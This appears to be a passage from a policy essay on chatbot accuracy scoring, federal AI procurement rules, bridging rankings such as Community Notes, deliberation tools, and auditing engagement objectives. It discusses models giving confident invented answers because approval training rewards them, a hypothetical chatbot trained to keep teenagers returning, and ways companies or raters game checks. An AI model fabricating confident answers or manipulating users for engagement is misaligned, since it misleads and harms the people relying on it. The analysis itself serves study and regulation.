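If a wrong answer loses three points (c = 3), a model that is 80% likely to be right would average 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At 70% it would average 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that a single model can take more risks in a pub quiz than on questions about drug doses.

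Declining to answer can do harm, but the rule does not penalise it. Someone who asks whether to call an ambulance needs a reply. If declining instead loses d points, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and d = 1, the model should answer once it is more than 50% likely to be right. The rule also gives every mistake the same penalty, whether the model gets a middle name or a drug dose wrong.

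Training on user approval, by contrast, can reward a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance, because human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 90% of right answers, 70% of wrong ones (because they rarely check) and 30% of replies that say "I don't know". A chatbot would then earn the most approval by always answering, even when its answer was certain to be wrong. This problem is separate from sycophancy, because the invented answer need not flatter anyone.

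Models have become much better at factual questions, but they still differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, found at its launch in November 2025 that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, includes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%.

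Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that can answer far fewer questions but guesses on only 4% of those it can't answer.

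| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 |
| Invented cautious model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 48 | 44 |

The better-informed model wins easily when the penalty for a mistake is one point and narrowly loses when it is three. A regulator that required chatbots to be "accurate" without setting the penalty would leave the company to choose it. Requiring a low hallucination rate isn't enough on its own either, since a chatbot that declines every question has a rate of zero.

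Users would have less trouble with guesses if they could recognise them. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models with downloadable weights. They asked each question in full and again with the key detail missing, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or refused only 33.7% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

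The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting and did not test the strongest commercial systems, so current chatbots may do better. But their results show why a test should include badly worded questions. A model that scores well on complete questions may still guess when a user leaves something out, as users often do.

### The US government's truth-seeking requirement

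*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, makes accuracy an objective for the language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

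Of the four meanings, the truth-seeking principle covers true claims and calibration. "Objectivity" might extend to a fair overall picture, but the order doesn't define the term. The order also doesn't restrict engagement objectives, so a company could train a model on thumbs-up clicks and sell it to an agency if its answers were truthful enough.

The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to obtain four things from every seller: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, instructions for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask how training affected factual accuracy and how the model scored on tests of honesty or accuracy, including tests that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. Sadi and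 colleagues' method would fit that description well, but the guidance specifies no test and sets no pass mark.

The guidance applies to any language model an agency buys, except for national security systems, where it is only encouraged. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Under the order, a seller that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

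Agencies have since written the principles into their own rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May on applying them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a clause in March 2026 that required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, but its June draft dropped that qualifier, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

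The version that took effect on 19 October is milder. It requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factually, and it drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that makes the model's answers markedly less truthful. The government may run automated tests for truthfulness and other qualities, and may suspend a model at any time. The clause is in force as agency policy, but GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking.

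The Defense Department followed on 20 October with a memo telling its buyers that they must comply with the White House directives. Attached to the memo are templates for requesting evidence from sellers and writing the principles into contracts, and each part of the department can adapt them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

"Reasonable efforts" is a sensible standard for a technology that can't be free of errors, but without a published test, neither the agency nor the seller can easily tell whether the seller has met it. An agency could provide a test by writing the answer-or-decline rule into the contract. For a tool that answers questions about veterans' benefits, it might collect 1,000 questions with known answers, leave details out of some of them, set c at 3 and require a minimum score. The seller would then know in advance how heavily the test would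 penalise a confident mistake.

### Who decides what is true

The main objection to an accuracy objective is that someone must decide what is true, and that person gains power over what other people see. For example, the executive order requires truthfulness but also describes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as a threat to reliable AI. Social scientists study both and disagree about how much they explain. An official who tested a model's truthfulness with questions about them could end up enforcing one side of that dispute.

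A government can reduce the risk by limiting the rule to settled questions, such as when polling stations close or what the maximum dose of paracetamol is. But people sometimes declare a question settled too early. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, and it stopped in May as investigations into the virus's origin continued. A list of settled questions therefore needs a quick way to remove items. The list will also be too short to cover most of what people read about politics or health.

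Another answer is to judge procedures instead of whether each claim is true. A platform could raise the scores of publishers that name their authors, publish corrections and separate news from opinion. For a chatbot, an inspector could check whether it cites sources that support its answers. This gives officials less room to favour their own opinions. But a publisher can follow every procedure and still be wrong, and the Tribune story would have passed such a test. Small publishers may also lack the staff to document their procedures.

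Platforms can also use several independent raters. In 2021 Allen, Rand and two colleagues found that small groups of ordinary Americans, balanced between the parties, agreed with fact-checkers about as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three rely on the same mistaken press release, the majority is no better than one rater. Balancing the parties helps with political bias but not with errors both sides share. Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, also depends on agreement between people who usually disagree.

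These answers suit different tasks. Settled questions work well for testing chatbots, because a tester can choose them in advance and doesn't need to cover everything users might ask. A feed carries millions of new posts a day, so procedures and balanced panels are more practical there, as long as they rate publishers rather than every post. For disputed questions, requiring a chatbot to state the disagreement is safer than requiring a particular answer.

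### Accuracy and relevance

A platform can't determine what a person needs to see from accuracy alone. A correct bus timetable for Osaka is useless to someone waiting for a bus in Leeds. Many posts, such as jokes and holiday photos, are neither accurate nor inaccurate, so a feed ranked only by accuracy would have no sensible place for them.

Accuracy also cannot rank a feed by itself. Thousands of posts about an election may be equally accurate, just as thousands of football videos may match a topic the user has ticked. A platform that breaks the tie by predicted watch time is still optimising for engagement, and the result could be a feed of true but alarming stories like the one about the doctor. A platform could instead rank posts by the topics and sources users have asked for, and use accuracy to rank posts lower if they are likely to mislead.

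## Replacing engagement with deliberation

For disputes that accurate information can't settle, some researchers want platforms to favour deliberation, an exchange of reasons in which people consider opposing views before judging. Two residents may agree on the accident figures and on every shop's takings, for example, but still disagree about whether their town should close its main shopping street to cars. Deliberation is hard to measure, so most of these researchers' experiments rank posts by something easier to measure.

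### Deliberation, civility, agreement and bridging

Civility means a polite tone, and people can be polite without discussing anything. Bridging means favouring content approved by people who usually disagree, but they may approve of it without learning anything about each other's reasons. The table gives four invented exchanges about the shopping street.

| Exchange | Civil | Both sides approve | Reasons exchanged |
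|---|---|---|---|
| A resident posts photos of last week's street fair | Yes | Yes | No |
| A post calls the council idiots for taking so long | No | Yes | No |
| A shopkeeper explains that deliveries would stop, and a cyclist suggests allowing vans before 10 a.m. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two residents argue angrily about accident figures until one admits to having misread them | No | No | Yes |

Deliberation also differs from agreement. The shopkeeper and the cyclist have deliberated even if they vote differently afterwards, and a crowd can agree unanimously without hearing any arguments.

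A bridging ranking would place the first three exchanges high and the argument about accident figures low. Researchers use bridging anyway because it needs only people's reactions, real or predicted, and a way to sort people into sides. To measure deliberation, a platform would have to know whether readers weighed an argument they disliked, which its logs don't record. Stray and colleagues expect that people whose posts both sides like will tend to have the other side in mind. That is plausible for the shopkeeper's post, but both sides also like the insult to the council.

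A platform could test for deliberation more directly by asking people to write down the best argument against their own position and letting their opponents judge whether they stated it fairly. This would cost too much for everyday ranking, but the platform could do it once or twice in a holdout experiment.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X. Users rate each other's corrections, called notes, as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's algorithm models each rating as a sum:

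r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r is the predicted rating that user u gives note n, and μ is a baseline for all ratings. The rater term iᵤ is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term iₙ is the helpfulness left after accounting for the other terms. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from which users tend to rate notes alike, without being given their party affiliation.

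X uses the note term alone to decide whether a note is helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the usual cut-offs as 0.40 or more for a helpful note, which X shows under the post, and −0.08 or less for an unhelpful one. Notes in between wait for more ratings.

Suppose the baseline is 0.30, every rater is equally generous (iᵤ = 0), 90 raters have viewpoint +1, and 10 have viewpoint −1. The larger group loves a partisan note that the smaller group rejects. In each group, half the raters find a second note helpful and half find it somewhat helpful.

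| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Average from all 100 | Viewpoint fₙ | Note term iₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| Shared note | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.45 | Yes |

For the partisan note, 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 gives the larger side's rating of 1, and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 gives the smaller side's rating of 0. A plain average of the ratings would have ranked the partisan note first.

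The real algorithm is stricter because it penalises large terms, and it penalises the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoints. If only the 90 had rated the partisan note, the algorithm would have had to attribute the 0.70 by which their rating exceeded the baseline to the note's helpfulness, its viewpoint or both. The penalties are smallest when the viewpoint accounts for five sixths of the 0.70, leaving a note term of about 0.12. Thousands more ratings from the same side would hardly change that term. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that one more favourable rating from a like-minded user can even lower a note's score.

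This strictness has presumably held back some accurate notes that would have helped readers. X's algorithm now handles about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and *Needs More Ratings* counts 529,847 notes that passed every other test in the algorithm's core component but fell short of 0.40.

The method seems to separate helpfulness from partisanship. When *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted a similar model, the note term distinguished published notes from rejected ones, while a note's position on the main axis of disagreement did not help. But Community Notes measures approval across a divide rather than deliberation, because raters never have to answer each other's arguments.

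### Five rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether bridging could also improve whole feeds. Its organisers invited researchers to propose new rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five rankings to each participant's feeds, except for a control group of 2,729 who kept the platforms' own rankings. The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party compared with warmth towards supporters of one's own. This is separate from disagreement about policy.

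Two of the rankings used language classifiers built by Google's Jigsaw unit. The simpler one averaged each post or comment's scores for reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, shared interests and personal stories. The other also subtracted points for features such as insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage.

Only some of these qualities have much to do with deliberation. Suppose a comment thanking a nurse scores 0.1 for reasoning, 0 for curiosity and 0.8 for each of the other four qualities, while a careful argument about hospital funding scores 0.9 for reasoning, 0.6 for curiosity and 0.3 for each of the other four. The thank-you ranks higher, with an average of 0.55 against 0.45. The researchers had a seventh classifier, for nuance, which was meant to find comments that considered several points of view. This is close to the definition of deliberation, but they dropped the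 classifier because it mostly detected long comments.

The table shows how each ranking changed an index of affective polarisation and the minutes people spent on each platform per day.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bridging posts and comments | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Raises bridging items and lowers toxic ones | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
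| Swaps political posts for ones that defy stereotypes, such as a liberal sceptical of immigration | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Swaps political posts for ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Stray and colleagues found that affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings. Only the toxicity and news rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own, and the study was too small to show that they worked better than the others. The ranking closest to the idea behind Community Notes was designed to find posts that supporters of both parties would value, and it had the smallest effect. However, it relied on a language model's predictions about average Republicans and Democrats,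 which the researchers had not systematically checked.

The index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters, rated on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees, with how comfortable they would be having friends from each party. The gap between thermometer ratings of the two parties' voters averaged about 40 degrees, and the new rankings narrowed it by 1.5 degrees. This is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce a change that large about 6% of the time. People seem to have warmed slightly towards the other party and cooled about as much towards their own.

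Stray and colleagues report that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. They present these as results for all five rankings, but the paper gives the same figures for the two Jigsaw rankings alone, so the figures may leave out the other three. A simple average of the five separate effects gives falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit and a rise of 0.13 on X. Nobody knows why the platforms differed, but time rose on X in both calculations, so a company can't assume that every alternative to engagement ranking will drive people away.

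The new feeds were also slightly less pleasant. People's experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations on an index covering whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly or seen content they thought bad for the world. The news and stereotype rankings accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and political news may be unpleasant to read in an election season.

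The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even people whose feeds contained extra news did no better at telling true headlines from false ones. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The null result most relevant to deliberation is on empathy. Participants rated how much they agreed that they found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view, and that it was important to try. Their answers didn't change. The experiment therefore supports bridging as a way to slightly reduce hostility, but gives no sign that people considered opposing views more than before.

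The sample limits how far the results generalise to other users. Of more than 17,000 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for inclusion and only 3,739 completed the final survey, although people dropped out at similar rates in every group. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension didn't work on phones, and participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on their computers, so most of their social media use may have stayed the same.

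### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiment that moved hostile political posts on X tested a narrower change. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

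After three days with their normal feeds, participants spent a week seeing either more or fewer hostile posts, or in a control group. Moving hostile posts lower in the feed cut exposure to them by 91%. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

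It is unclear whether such a change would reduce use of X. In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent, likes or reposts, but The Decoder, summarising the journal article, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and gave fewer likes.

The 1.5-degree effect that Stray and colleagues report is not directly comparable to the 2.1-degree effect found on X, though they call the two similar. The X figure measures the change in warmth towards the other party, whereas theirs measures the change in the gap in warmth between the two parties, which includes cooling towards people's own party. If about half of their effect came from warmth towards the other party, the comparable figure would be roughly 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect on X. The difference between 0.7 and 2.1 could still be due to chance, because the uncertainty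 range for the X estimate is 0.2 to 4.1.

The experiment on X could also be expected to find a larger effect, because everyone in it had a feed with at least 5% political content, the intervention removed nearly all hostile posts from those feeds, and the survey came the day after the intervention ended. People in the Challenge had had the new rankings for three to four months by the final survey, so its smaller figure is probably the better guide to lasting change.

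Both teams compare their effects with the long-term rise in American polarisation. The gap between the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a 1.5-degree reduction reverses about two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the gap is still very large, at about 39 degrees. One-off methods, such as a conversation with someone from the other party, narrow the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect wears off.

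*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post about its results, argues that a platform would get larger effects by changing everyone's feed. The platform could reach phones, less hostile users would share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. Neither the Challenge's experiments on individuals nor the chronological-feed experiments could detect any of this. But publishers may learn to sound conciliatory without becoming fairer, so the long-run effect could be smaller than the organisers hope. Some of the organisers are now building open-source rankings for Bluesky, which should make it possible to test this.

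Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment on Bluesky that compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and a feed that ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower and constructive dialogue higher. The third feed cut exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

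### Polis and the Habermas Machine

A public consultation, unlike a feed, is meant to reach a decision, and developers have built tools for that purpose. One is Polis, open-source software for asking large groups about one question. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to each other, so they have little opportunity to quarrel. The software groups people by how they vote and then looks for statements that every group supports.

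In a 2021 paper on Polis, its developers describe a score for this, which multiplies the level of agreement in each group:

G = (a₁ + 1)/(v₁ + 2) × (a₂ + 1)/(v₂ + 2) × …

Here a is the number of people in a group who agreed with a statement, and v is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 stop a few votes from counting as unanimous support. Suppose 80 residents favour closing the shopping street and 20 oppose it.

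| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the street permanently" | 72 | 4 | 76% | 0.89 × 0.23 = 0.20 |
| "Close it on Sundays for a three-month trial" | 48 | 12 | 60% | 0.60 × 0.59 = 0.35 |

The trial wins although fewer people support it, because the score gives the smaller group as much influence as the larger one.

Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 to consult the public on regulating Uber. Participants split into a group that favoured the company and one that opposed it, but both supported statements on issues such as insurance and passenger safety, and the new rules reflected several of these. The case shows that Polis can find common ground that a government will act on, but not that it changed anyone's mind, because the software records votes on statements and there was no comparison group. Most of the exchange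 of reasons took place afterwards, in a public meeting with Uber, taxi drivers and officials.

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, comes closer to deliberation. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about reasoned public debate. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, a second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a simulated election based on those rankings picks the winner. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to write a new one.

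In *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, and the revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population.

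The 56% is a modest win, and the human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals. The rise in agreement is also hard to interpret. People may have changed their minds because they read a good argument, or because they read a fluent statement of what the group thought. Participants wrote to the machine and not to each other, so they could have converged without understanding why anyone disagreed.

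Both tools need a defined question and people willing to spend time on it, so neither could replace the objective of a general feed. They suit a council, or a platform that wants its users to help write a rule, such as one defining political content.

### Minority views and justified anger

A ranking that requires approval from both sides will tend to hide views that most people on both sides dislike, and some of those views later prove right. Shortly before the March on Washington in August 1963, a Gallup poll found that most Americans who had heard of the planned civil rights protest viewed it unfavourably. A bridging feed at the time might have given the march's organisers very little reach.

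Defenders of reranking point out that it removes nothing, as Chenyan Jia, who co-led the X experiment, does in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*. Reranking still reduces how many people see a post, because few scroll far enough to find one near the bottom. This is why lowering hostile posts cut exposure to them by 91%. A better safeguard is to use bridging only for posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, so that supporters of an unpopular cause can still reach each other. A guaranteed minimum reach for political posts would also help them find new supporters.

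Penalising anger can also demote legitimate complaints. In Jigsaw's classifier, moral outrage means anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's values. That covers both a tenant whose landlord has ignored a broken fire alarm for a year and someone inventing a grievance. The harm depends on how heavily a ranking weights outrage against other qualities. In the Challenge's toxicity ranking, outrage could lower a post's score by at most 0.06 points and an insult by 0.13, while good reasoning could raise it by 0.17. The tenant's post could therefore still rank well if it set out the dates and the landlord's replies. A platform that wants deliberation should penalise threats and insults much more than anger, and perhaps not penalise anger at all.

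### Gaming and the choice of divide

People can also game a bridging system by pretending to belong to the other side. In the Community Notes example, the smaller side gave the partisan note an average of 0. Suppose ten of the note's supporters build up rating histories that make them look like opponents and then rate the note helpful. The smaller side's average rises to 0.50 and the note term to 0.45, which is enough for X to show the note. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X has added defences, including software that detects groups of accounts rating together and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings. These defences make an attack slower and more difficult but can't rule it out, since a patient infiltrator behaves exactly like a real opponent until rating the note they want shown.

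The outcome also depends on which divide the system bridges. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X's released code places every rater and note on a single axis. The Challenge used the divide between Democrats and Republicans. Neither approach would detect a conflict that cuts across the divide it uses. Suppose a post proposes removing all parking from the shopping street, including the bays for disabled drivers. If disabled drivers make up 10% of each party's supporters and oppose the idea, while everyone else likes it, then 90% of each party approves and the post is rated as strongly bridging.

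*Two Fault Lines* adds a second axis of disagreement to Community Notes, which can reveal some of these conflicts. But each extra axis adds another group that has to agree on a note, and half a million notes already fail to get enough agreement with one axis. Polis doesn't need a divide chosen in advance, because it forms groups from votes on the question itself. Three disabled drivers among a hundred voters would probably be too few to form a group, though, so a council using Polis to decide about the street would still have to ask them separately.

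## Checking and enforcing compliance

A company can delete predicted watch time from its ranking formula and still choose the videos that keep people watching. It can replace the deleted term with a proxy, such as the predicted chance that a user will return tomorrow, or launch only the feed versions that raise usage. An inspector who read only the new formula would find nothing wrong. Enforcement therefore has to cover all four levels at which a company can set an engagement objective: training targets, ranking weights, launch tests and company targets.

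### Evasion at each level

A company barred from pursuing engagement among under-18s could stop rewarding its chatbot for long conversations and instead train it to have "successful" ones. It might label a conversation successful if the user starts another within 24 hours. The training target would no longer include time spent, but the chatbot would still learn to say whatever brings teenagers back. An inspector would discover this only by asking how the company produced the labels.

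The company replaces predicted minutes watched in its video ranking score with a term called "interest match". A model estimates the match from what each teenager has watched longest, so the videos stay in the same order, with a prank video scoring 0.9 and a cooking lesson 0.3. The name would be accurate if the model had learned from teenagers' survey answers.

Small gains from launch tests add up. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of the feed every three months, and the versions' effects on time spent average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The highest of 20 random draws is typically about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so shipping the version that people use longest adds about 0.93% to time spent each time. If the tests are accurate and the gains persist, time spent will be about 12% higher after three years.

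A company can move its engagement target to another team. For example, the ranking engineers might earn bonuses for good survey ratings, while a separate growth team has to raise the number of teenagers who open the app every day. The growth team writes the notifications and can veto new rankings. If the law makes the company disclose only the ranking team's targets, the growth team's target stays hidden.

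Companies can still monitor usage for legitimate reasons, so the practical test of compliance is whether a company would release a version that users rate more highly but use less often.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents and staff targets | What the company wanted, what it knew and how it chose between versions | Effects nobody measured; decisions nobody wrote down |
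| Weights and training targets | Which signals the system uses and how much they count | Selection through launch tests |
| Dummy accounts and donated data | How the system responds to chosen behaviour and what some real users see | The company's reasons; small or slow effects |
| Holdout experiments | Effects on users over months | Which change caused them and why the company made it |

Internal documents give the best evidence of intent. Facebook's documents, for example, show that Zuckerberg made a safety change conditional on its effect on "meaningful social interactions". But they usually emerge late. Meta surveyed minors about harms such as hate speech and unwanted sexual advances, and Moehring and colleagues note that the findings became public only through litigation with state attorneys general. Common Sense Media (2026), a campaign group that co-sponsored California's AB 1709, also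 credits lawsuits, including one that Meta settled in late August, with exposing the industry's documents.

Regular disclosure is faster but easier to fake. Moehring and colleagues warn that a platform could judge its teams by one set of targets and publish another, so they want independent auditors to check the published set.

A complete log of launch tests would be especially useful because an inspector could infer the company's priorities from the versions it chose to ship. If survey ratings and time spent moved in opposite directions in 40 tests, and the company shipped the version with longer use in 36 of them, that would be strong evidence of an engagement objective, whatever the company called it. The law would have to require surveys in the tests, because otherwise the company could avoid creating this evidence by measuring only time spent.

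Published weights can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose a platform gives each predicted minute of viewing a weight of 6. If it switches to measuring viewing in seconds, the weight becomes 0.1. A two-minute prediction still earns 12 points, but viewing time now looks unimportant. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. If that standard deviation is 1.5 minutes, or 90 seconds, the result is 9 in either unit. The adjustment would also make X's weight of −234 on reports easier to interpret, because the predicted chance of a report varies very little.

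To protect trade secrets, Moehring and colleagues would have platforms publish only which quartile each weight falls in. X's models make about sixty predictions, so the top quartile would hold about fifteen weights, and readers couldn't tell whether one of them outweighed the rest combined. A regulator could ask for the exact figures in confidence. Where a neural network estimates value directly, Moehring and colleagues want the platform to report how it built the training labels or the reward, which would reveal the invented chatbot's definition of a "successful" conversation.

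Outsiders can run some tests without the company's help. To test whether a feed uses watch time, a regulator could create pairs of dummy accounts that claim to be 14 and tick football as an interest. One account in each pair lingers on clips of fans fighting and the other skips them. If the accounts that linger are consistently shown more fights, the feed is responding to behaviour that Article 10 of the proposed KIDS Act would require it to ignore by default. But the test wouldn't reveal whether the company had chosen this version of the feed because it raised usage, since both accounts would get the same version.

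Dummy accounts also miss rare behaviour. The companion app Flourish gave no manipulative farewells in 200 trials, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. A platform might also recognise test accounts and treat them differently.

Donated data avoids that problem because it comes from real people, as in the Twitter audit of 806 users. But volunteers differ from other users, and browser extensions usually miss what people see on their phones. Moehring and colleagues suggest that countries outside the United States could require platforms to publish samples of their most widely seen public posts and of the posts in a typical session. Researchers could compare donated feeds with these samples.

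Moehring and colleagues propose holdout experiments in which a platform keeps one group of users on a frozen version of the feed for at least 12 months. The platform would track how many people in each group still used it daily after one, six and twelve months, survey users in both groups, and measure harms or benefits such as changes in well-being. It could still change both groups' feeds to prevent immediate harm, for example by showing fewer posts about self-harm, as long as the changes didn't raise engagement or revenue.

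Long-term holdout experiments are feasible, since Meta has run one on advertising and Twitter one on personalised feeds, each for years. But a platform can rig the comparison if it stops retraining the models that serve the holdout group, because the old feed then gets steadily worse and makes the new one look better. Auditors would therefore need to inspect both systems.

A regulator learns little from comparing this year's feed with last year's if both maximise watch time. To test a new restriction, it could have platforms introduce the restricted feed to a random half of their teenage users some months before the legal deadline. The other half would serve as the control group while the old feed was still lawful.

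### How large a holdout must be

The effects of a ranking change are often small compared with the differences between users. Suppose daily use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes and a regulator wants to detect a change of half a minute. The regulator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting a real change of that size. For two groups of equal size, the number of users needed in each is:

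n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 60² / 0.5² ≈ 226,000

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and 80% requirements. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference to be detected, halving that difference quadruples the number of users needed.

| Difference in daily use | Users in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,260 |
| 1 minute | 56,500 |
| 30 seconds | 226,000 |
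| 15 seconds | 904,000 |

A platform can use a smaller holdout because it can compare held-out users with everyone else. If that comparison group is very large, about 113,000 held-out users are enough to detect a half-minute difference in use. Adjusting for each person's earlier use cuts that number by about half, to roughly 58,000, if earlier and later use have a correlation of 0.7.

A sample of 113,000 people is only 0.25% of the users of a platform with 45 million users in the EU. Outsiders cannot recruit 58,000 people, and even the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had only 9,386 participants. Outsiders therefore need the platform's cooperation to measure small effects on time spent.

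Effects on the heaviest users are even harder to detect. A representative holdout of 113,000 people would include only 1,130 from the heaviest 1% of users. Even if their use varied no more than other people's, the test could reliably detect only changes of about five minutes or more in this group. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to include more heavy users and minors than a representative sample would.

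### Disclosure, audits and data access

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's model bill would turn most of these proposals into law. Platforms would have to describe every input to their recommenders and publish the weights, grouped into quarters by their importance to the system's output. This grouping means a platform shouldn't gain anything by measuring time in seconds instead of minutes. Each year, platforms would also have to publish the targets of the teams that design the recommenders and the results of a 12-month holdout. An independent auditor would check the holdout annually, but the bill doesn't require an audit of the team targets, which Moehring and colleagues consider easy to fake.

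Article 27 of the EU's DSA already requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders. Moehring and colleagues reviewed these explanations in 2025 and found that only TikTok and Snap gave any information about the parameters' relative weights. Both said engagement signals counted most. No platform disclosed the metrics it used to judge either its recommenders or the teams behind them.

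Besides assessing their risks, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, find that in three rounds of assessments, platforms largely avoided addressing the risks of engagement-based design and concentrated on users who post illegal or prohibited content. The researchers are campaigning for stricter consumer law, but their finding is consistent with the European Commission's complaint that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use. An audit of a risk assessment is of little use if neither the platform nor the auditor examines how the company chooses between versions of its product. The Commission can take enforcement action when it considers an assessment careless or a platform's countermeasures ineffective.

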